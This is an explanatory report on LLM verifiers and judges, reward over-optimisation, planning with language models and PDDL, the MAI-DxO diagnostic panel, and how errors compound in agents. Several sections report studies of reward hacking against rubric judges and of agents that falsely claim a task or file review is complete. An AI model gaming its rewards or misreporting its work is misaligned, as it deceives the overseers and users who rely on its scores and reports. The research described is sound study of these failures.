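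A verifier can also lower the solve rate by rejecting correct answers. A coding agent solved 32.5% of a set of real software repair tasks with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts through a language-model verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because the scaffold had no second attempt to fall back on when the verifier rejected a correct repair. Iyengar's method selected no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

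### Picking a winner

Best-of-n selection generates n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no threshold, so it always returns something. With many candidates, the result depends on the judge's accuracy at the top of its scale, which can differ from its accuracy elsewhere. In Iyengar's data, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many evaluators gave 86% to 93% on the mathematics questions, compared with about 81% for judges' votes. On the science questions it gave only about 43%, less than a single judge call.

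Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a tournament, which compares candidates in pairs, to choose between complete agent runs in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. For each pair, the judge scores both runs on a 20-level scale. The scaffold averages the possible scores for each run, weighted by their probabilities, then converts the difference between the two averages into a probability that one run beats the other.

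The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of runs, so the scaffold first arranges the runs in a random ring and compares only neighbours. Each run appears once in the first position and once in the second, which helps offset position bias. The scaffold then compares the remaining runs only with the leaders from this round. For 20 runs and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

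The fine scale matters because two long runs often look about equally good. In one pair, only the successful run included a proper check that a rewritten database query gave the same results as the original. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale rated the two runs as tied in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the successful run in the other 12. The averaged 20-level scores were higher for the successful run in 77 trials and lower in 23.

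On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single runs. Choosing from five runs by tournament raised this to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On the software repairs, the scaffold chose between runs by three different models, and success rose from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. The best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, so the tournament gained only 1.4 points over always using that model.

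Gathering evidence may work better than scoring. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared the two on five runs for each of 89 terminal tasks, using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the verifier. The verifier picked a successful run on 74 tasks by scoring and on 80 by gathering evidence, out of 86 tasks that had a successful run. The choice of run affected the result on only 36 tasks, so a gain of six is substantial. But the paper counted a task as a success for the evidence-based method if any of its top-ranked runs had succeeded, so ties may have raised its total.

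### When the score rises and quality falls

Resampling with a fixed false-positive rate levels off at a ceiling. Selection by score can do worse, because the true quality of the winner may fall as the number of candidates grows, even while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

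score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in a judge's scores makes the top-scoring answer look better than it is, but ordinary noise doesn't make quality fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the case in which quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, so expected quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the scores must have some other flaw, such as a few enormous errors or a bias towards features that make answers worse.

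Gao and colleagues measured the decline with reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between answers to give each answer a score. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model stood in for people. Smaller ones learned from its choices and then selected the best of n answers. True quality, as scored by the large model, followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

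The expression under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the model would normally write. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in quality is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers and peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150. It then falls to 0.95 for 1,000 answers and 0.66 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from results for up to 1,000 answers, and that form correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

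Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since given a law that relates the outcome to the amount of comparison data and closely fits the paper's experiments. Both studies used a large model as the standard of quality, so they measure how far one model's scores drift from another's, which may differ from how far they drift from human opinion.

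As n grows, quality can rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. A builder therefore has to check quality at several values of n.

Some remedies rely less on the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the rise and fall on school mathematics problems, and avoided it by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a different method on robots, in which the scaffold drew one of 75 candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and completing the task.

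### Judges as training rewards

A judge's errors matter far more when its scores are used to train a model than when they are used to choose between ten answers. In training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training program makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the model may have learned to produce whatever the judge tends to overrate.

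For tasks without an answer key, developers often use rubric rewards. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 3 points for stating the dose, 2 for warning signs and 1 for clear language. A clear answer with the dose but no warning signs earns 4/6, or 0.67.

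In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

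Claude could be wrong too, but if each judge's strictness had stayed constant, both judges' scores would have risen and fallen with the true quality. A fixed difference in strictness therefore can't explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose.

A better judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model separately with a weak judge and a strong one. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share three leading models all rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

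Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a better judge can't fix, which is that training can improve answers by the rubric's criteria while making them worse in other ways. The three leading models preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

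The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer could mislead. A model can therefore earn points by adding more material.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. The judge still applies the same criteria to all responses to a prompt, which keeps the comparison fair. Late in training, this raised Claude's scores by up to 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science, but the best science version still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping near the peak would have helped more, and a builder can find the peak by having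 a stronger judge grade a sample of answers during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

Using judges that reason also helps only partly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with small judges and graded the models with a much larger one. Quality collapsed when the small judges didn't reason, whereas with reasoning judges it peaked higher and then fell less.

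*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models trained against prompted judges of school mathematics easily learned to earn undeserved rewards by giving ordinary wrong solutions. A filter for suspicious text would probably miss these solutions.

Judges can help in training when their scores are added to an exact reward. Kwok and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers, then added a judge's score for the reasoning. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, all the attempts get the same exact reward, but the judge can still rank them. With the judge's score, the model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. Adding a judge's score in a similar way raised a simulated robot's final success rate from 69% to 76%.

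### Deciding that a task is finished

Agents need a success check to decide when to stop, try again or start something new. *Voyager*, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, is an early example. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes *Voyager*'s three parts, which are a component that chooses a task, another that writes code to carry it out, and a critic that decides whether it worked. If it didn't, the agent tries again with the critic's feedback. Code that the critic approves goes into a library for later use, so a wrong "yes" would add a faulty skill.

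To test its critic, *Voyager* (2023) compared the full system with one that revised its code for three rounds without any check. The version without the critic discovered 73% fewer items. This shows that Voyager needed a success check, though it doesn't show how often the critic was right. Minecraft also makes checking fairly easy, because an agent that has made an iron sword has one in its inventory.

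Success is harder to check when the main evidence is the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program had compared the final database with the correct one. In some failures, the agent falsely claimed success, for example by telling a customer that a refund was on its way when the database contained no refund. Such cases made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

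Those percentages are shares of failures. Across all the conversations, 616 ended in a false claim, or about 6%.

Advani then asked five language models to spot the false claims. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when given a description of the correct outcome, because they were more likely to accept a run as complete if it ended confidently. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani had identified the false claims partly by their wording, which could have favoured the classifier, but masking the most predictive words hardly changed its performance. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

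Newer agents still make false claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review. A program checked the logs and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

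Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The scaffold can detect these false claims without a judge by comparing the list of files with the log.

Even a real test result may not show that the whole task is done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the wrong copy of the project, so the requested update never arrived.

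Agents can also fail to notice success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes of a simulated environment, but in 201 of them it didn't report success and mostly kept moving around. A scaffold that checked the goal state directly could have stopped the agent.

### Checks that a computer can run exactly

Some tasks have a verifier that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses such a verifier to search for better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes and runs an evaluator on each new version. The best programs become the starting points for further changes. The evaluator is ordinary code, usually written by the user. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists uses of AlphaEvolve,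 including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits and multiplying matrices.

An evaluator with no false positives removes the resampling ceiling. In the earlier example, where 2% of answers are right, 165 attempts would then give a 95% chance of returning a right answer, and the only drawback of more attempts would be the extra compute. Exact scoring also lets a system use proposals from an unreliable model, since bad ones fail the check.

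A check that runs code can still be incomplete. The tests in Stroebl and colleagues' study gave exact results for the inputs they contained but missed errors on other inputs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar gap in an evaluator. The evolved programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep, without exceeding a fixed limit. One program kept everything because a piece of code was missing, and it scored well because the evaluator never checked the limit. The researchers added that check and ran the tests again.

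Working out everything an evaluator should check can take a long time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it towards valid solutions.

Proof checkers have the same limitation. They confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose a bicycle-hire company wants proof that its software never promises one bike to two customers, but the formal statement accidentally covers only days without bookings. A valid proof would be easy to find but useless. Someone has to compare the statement with what the company wanted, and if a language model does this, the system depends on a judge again.

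A verifier can only accept or reject the candidates it receives, so making it stricter doesn't ensure that the accepted results are valuable. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) tested weak, standard and strict versions of exact checks on automated research in two domains. Stricter checks didn't lead to better discoveries, and a later analysis suggested that the mix of sources proposing candidates mattered more.

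## Planning with a language model

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. If a state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment, an action a is possible when all its preconditions are in s, and it produces the new state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

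where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal.

Suppose a robot arm has to stack three blocks into a tower, with A on B and B on C. At the start, A and B are on the table and C is on A. The arm can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block or the block it will land on. A language model might propose putting B on C and then A on B.

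| Step | Precondition | State before the step | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put B on C | Nothing on B or C | C on A, B on the table | Yes |
| Put A on B | Nothing on A or B | B on C, C on A | No, C is on A |

The plan fails at its second step because A is by then underneath the other two blocks. It still reads well because its two steps match the two parts of the goal. A valid plan starts by putting C on the table.

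A program can find this mistake by calculating each state in turn, so planning has an exact verifier whenever someone has written down what the actions do. Researchers usually write this in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file describes the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. An action that moves a block from the table onto another block could look like this:

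```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (not (= ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?y))))
```

Here "clear" means nothing is on top. A classical planner is a program that searches for a valid plan using only these two files.

### Ways to catch an impossible step

SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers presented in 2022, combines a language model with a learned estimate of what the robot can do. The robot has a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge. At each step, the scaffold scores every skill:

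score = p(skill is a useful next step) × p(skill succeeds from here).

The language model supplies the first probability, based on the instruction and the steps so far. The second comes from a network trained on the robot's experience with that skill. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, and the scaffold adds that skill to the prompt and scores all the skills again.

In the block example, suppose the arm has already put B on C. The language model might now give "put A on B" a probability of 0.9 and "put B back on the table" 0.05. If their chances of success are 0.01 and 0.9, multiplying gives scores of 0.009 and 0.045, so the arm puts B back on the table. It avoids the impossible step, but it has already wasted one by putting B on C. That step was feasible, and scoring one step at a time doesn't show that it blocks a later one.

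A classical planner looks ahead. LLM+P, a system from 2023, uses one to find the plan and uses the language model only to translate. The model turns a request in ordinary language into a PDDL task file, then turns the finished plan back into ordinary language. A person still has to supply the domain file. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain, and that models could help write task files from plain instructions.

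The planner can return a wrong plan if the language model translates the task incorrectly. If the model leaves out the fact that C is on A, the planner may return the same faulty two-step plan, which is valid for the task file but not for the real blocks.

In LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model writes the plan and a set of critics checks it. A critic for preconditions would reject the block plan and report that step 2 fails because A isn't clear. The scaffold adds this error to the prompt, the model revises the plan, and the loop continues until every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out. If the critics are exact, the loop never accepts a plan that breaks a written precondition, however unreliable the model is, but it may end without a plan.

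When the actions have no formal description, an agent can act, look at the result and replan, as Intelligent Go-Explore did. The agent then discovers errors in its plan by acting, for example when a door it expected to open turns out to be locked. This works well in a game that the scaffold can restore to an earlier state. It works poorly for actions such as irreversible payments, because the agent may learn that they can't be undone only after taking them.

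Replanning after every action also uses a lot of tokens. A study summarised on Megagon Labs' page *Compound AI System* compared it with writing a full plan first and replanning only when something went wrong. On questions that required several lookups, the two methods were equally accurate, but planning in full first used between a third and half as many tokens. The researchers limit this conclusion to well-defined data tasks. In a less predictable setting, an unexpected result early on could make most of a long plan useless.

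### From "can't plan" to rivalling the planners

The paper that proposed LLM-Modulo says in its title that language models can't plan but can help with planning. Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark whose block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The language models of the time couldn't solve even these reliably.

PlanBench also disguised its tasks to test whether models were reasoning about actions or repeating familiar text about blocks. The "Mystery" version renames picking up a block "attack" and changes other terms similarly, but keeps the same rules. The new names don't affect a classical planner, because it never uses their meaning. Some early language models failed every disguised task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or training models further on planning didn't change the overall result.

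Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models couldn't have seen the solutions. The models received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A program called VAL checked every plan.

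The researchers made a second version of each task by replacing all the names with random strings, so that "clear" might become "qx7". They compared the models with three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, and gave each planner 30 minutes per task.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 0% |
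| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 64% |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 57% | 57% |
| DecStar, competition winner | 63% | 63% |
| Scorpion Maidu, competition winner | 65% | 65% |

Performance jumps between GPT-4.1 and the models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Corrêa and colleagues think this training is the likely cause. Disguising tasks by changing the names also hurts newer models less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks when the names changed, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini reasoned for longer on the disguised tasks, however, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

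In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure, for example working out that boxes pushed around a grid must be Sokoban, a well-known puzzle game. It did this in four of the eight domains but never in the rest. The disguise lowered its total by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If memories of familiar puzzles had raised its scores, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

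The tasks varied greatly in size. The next table gives the range of sizes in each domain and the number of tasks solved out of 45.

| Domain | Size | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 5 to 477 blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 4 to 284 children | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Painting floor tiles | 12 to 899 tiles | 25 | 18 | 21 |
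| Running a lift | 1 to 470 passengers | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 1 to 29 rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 1 to 78 boxes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 1 to 474 spanners | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Delivering packages | 3 to 49 vehicles | 30 | 34 | 33 |

The smallest block task has as many blocks as the largest in PlanBench. GPT-4.1 solved three of the 45 tasks, GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. The results are grouped by domain, not size, so they don't show how quickly success falls as tasks grow. Still, several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a 1,729-step plan for a lift task.

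Gemini's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks out of 360, which could easily be luck with one attempt per task. The lead also depends on the choice of domains, since Gemini was 21 tasks ahead on sandwiches and 15 behind on rovers. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, and coordinating several rovers involves less repetition.

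A builder with PDDL files can run both a classical planner and a language model, check their plans with VAL, and keep whichever is valid. Based on the domain totals, this would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks (78%). It makes sense to run the classical planner first, since it often finishes within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

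The early verdict no longer holds for language models in general. Models from 2025 and 2026 produce long, valid plans without help, even when the names mean nothing, and Google has released stronger models since. But part of the argument behind the verdict still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and there is no guarantee that a language model will find a plan when one exists or that the plan it returns is valid. The case for exact critics is therefore as strong as before, although the loop between model and critic should now need fewer rounds. Classical planners also still have a clear advantage at finding the shortest plan, which this benchmark didn't require.

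### When the planner also writes the checks

Most requests to an agent come without a PDDL file, so VAL can't check the plans made for them. For example, nobody has written down the preconditions of "find out which supplier caused the delay". *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes the missing checks itself.

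The planner, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, splits a task into subtasks and records which ones depend on the results of others. For each subtask, it names the expected outputs and writes the tests they must pass. Some tests are short Python programs that check, for example, that a result is a positive number. Others are plain-language instructions for a model that acts as a judge.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out each subtask. If its output fails any test, the scaffold returns the error and lets the model try again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner receives a record of what went wrong and writes a new plan, for up to five rounds.

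Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP against GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools, and against two simpler planning systems. One of these had no checks, and the other had a general model judge that received each subtask's instructions and decided whether the output met them.

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan without checks | Plan with general judge | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
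| School mathematics | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Hard programming | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Short programming | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Questions needing several news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

Dividing the work without checks made the results worse on all five sets. The smaller model did most of the work in the planning systems, and it could misread an instruction at each handover. The planner's own tests more than offset the loss, but the gain over GPT-4.1 alone was tiny on the Olympiad problems and about three of the 74 tasks on hard programming.

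With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6% on the news questions, while Claude alone scored 84.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already answers well, writing a good plan may be harder than answering directly.

One Olympiad problem shows how a planner's test can help. It asks whether some value of x is never a solution of

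(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the smaller model returned both. But at x = −2 the numerator is zero too, so −2 solves the equation for every a, and only 2 is right. The general judge saw only the step with the denominator and accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan passed the full expression on to the next step and included a Python test of the result, which failed. On its next attempt, the smaller model got the right answer.

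The tests let many other errors through. On the Olympiad problems, Xu and colleagues report false positives of 55.4% for VeriMAP and 65.4% for the general judge. These seem to be shares of all problems, since the general judge's false positives and the accuracy add up to exactly 100% on hard programming. If so, VeriMAP's tests passed about 94% of its wrong final answers, and an answer that passed was right only about 42% of the time. Retrying contributes to this, as in any search that continues until something passes.

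The tests can also be too strict. On short programming tasks, they rejected correct results in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the general judge. An output is rejected if it fails even one test, so a single badly written test can rule out a good result.

Planner-written tests are weakest when the planner has misinterpreted the request. Suppose a bicycle-hire company asks for a list of the bikes that need a service this month, and the planner interprets this as bikes whose service date falls this month. The list then leaves out a bike whose brake service has been overdue since spring. It still passes the planner's test, which checks that every date on the list is in the current month.

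If the planner misunderstands the request, the rest of the system is unlikely to correct the mistake. The models that carry out the subtasks never receive the original request, and the verifier applies only the tests it is given. Replanning doesn't help, because it starts only when a test fails. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often such misunderstandings occur, but they warn that VeriMAP depends heavily on its planner.

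A builder can reduce the risk by getting at least one test from a source other than the model that wrote the plan. The bicycle company could keep a short list of bikes that a mechanic knows are overdue and check that they appear in the result. A second model could also compare the result with the original request without seeing the plan, although it may misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the first.

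### Planning questions and medical tests

A doctor can't plan every step of a diagnosis at the start, because each answer or test result changes what is worth asking next. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) applies this kind of planning to simulated patients. The state is what the system knows about the patient, the actions are questions and tests, and the goal is a diagnosis it is confident enough to commit to. No exact check can confirm that the system ordered the right test.

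Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an early version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026. One language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading conditions.
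- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. It then has to replan with whatever it has learned.

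*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (DoNews, 2026) retells a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without the panel focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

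The simulations use 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records from emergency departments, according to *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026). The doctor or the system starts with a few sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36.1%. Physicians without references scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The gap was smaller on the emergency cases, which are more typical of everyday medicine. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on those and physicians scored 46.8%.

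These results don't show how much of the lead comes from the panel and how much from the underlying model. The 2025 version helps separate the two, because it also tested OpenAI's o3 with a minimal prompt. The costs are estimates of US prices for the visits and tests.

| Who made the diagnosis, 2025 version | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
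| o3 with a minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The model alone accounts for most of the lead over physicians. One panel without a budget diagnosed only about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, which isn't statistically significant, but it cut the cost by 40%. So for a strong model, the panel mainly made investigations cheaper. Weaker models gained more accuracy from it, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

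In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 on its own suspected poisoning from antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered toxins available in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. It confirmed the answer with a specific test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

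### Models on both sides of the test

Language models also ran much of the evaluation. A model called the gatekeeper had the full case file, including the diagnosis, and answered each question or test order. If the file didn't contain a result, the gatekeeper made up a realistic one, according to the team's benchmark page, *SDBench*. An earlier version replied that the result wasn't available, but that revealed which tests didn't lead toward the diagnosis.

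Another model judges the final diagnosis against the one in the file on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct. The 2025 version also used a model to convert test orders into standard billing codes for the cost estimate. That model found a code for more than 98% of the orders, and a model estimated the price of the rest.

In 2025, Nori and colleagues had physicians check both main components, the gatekeeper and the judge. The physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 final diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from other physicians. The graders disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. Agreement between the graders and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'.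 The judge had an easier task than most in this report because it had a reference diagnosis to compare with. Generous grading is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points.

The invented test results are harder to assess. A model with access to the diagnosis may produce fewer misleading findings than a real patient's tests would, and a reviewer looking for leaks might not object. Physicians and MAI-DxO faced the same gatekeeper, so this should help both, but it could help MAI-DxO more if it ordered more of the tests that the file didn't cover.

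The comparison with physicians is also limited because they were generalists working alone, whereas in practice they would refer many of these patients to specialists. The journal cases include no healthy patients, so testing on them can't show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. When a planner orders tests, such a false alarm can lead to more tests and unnecessary treatment.

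Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will also test how well the system judges which patients in emergency waiting rooms need care first. Real patients forget things, give vague answers and are sometimes only mildly ill, and the gatekeeper was not designed to imitate any of this.

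## How errors combine across components

A planner, the workers that carry out its plan and the judge that checks the result each make errors at some rate. How often the whole system fails depends on those rates, on whether one error makes others more likely, and on whether the judge tends to miss the kinds of errors the workers make.

In the simplest case, a task has N steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and one failure ruins the task. Then

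P(success) = p^N.

At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed 90% of the time, but 100 steps succeed only about 37% of the time.

Checking each step can make a system much more reliable. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, a check catches a share c of the failed steps and never rejects a good one, and the scaffold retries each caught step once. A step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)·c·p.

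| Steps, at 99% each | No check | Check catches half of failures | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 60% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 58% |

The table assumes that a retry is a fresh attempt with the same 99% chance of success. If the model repeats its mistake every time, the check catches it but the task still fails, and success over 100 steps stays at 37%. For a retry to work, the scaffold must also be able to undo the failed step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents that were restored from a checkpoint repeated actions they had already completed, including payments.

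### Why real agents depart from the formula

The same formula works with time in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, it has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Ord, proposed this model, which predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a smaller fraction, between a sixth and a quarter.

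That gap suggests that agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on, a view Ord adopted in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 49% of one-hour tasks and 33% of ten-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to drop sharply after the first hour, although it is constant within every task, because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

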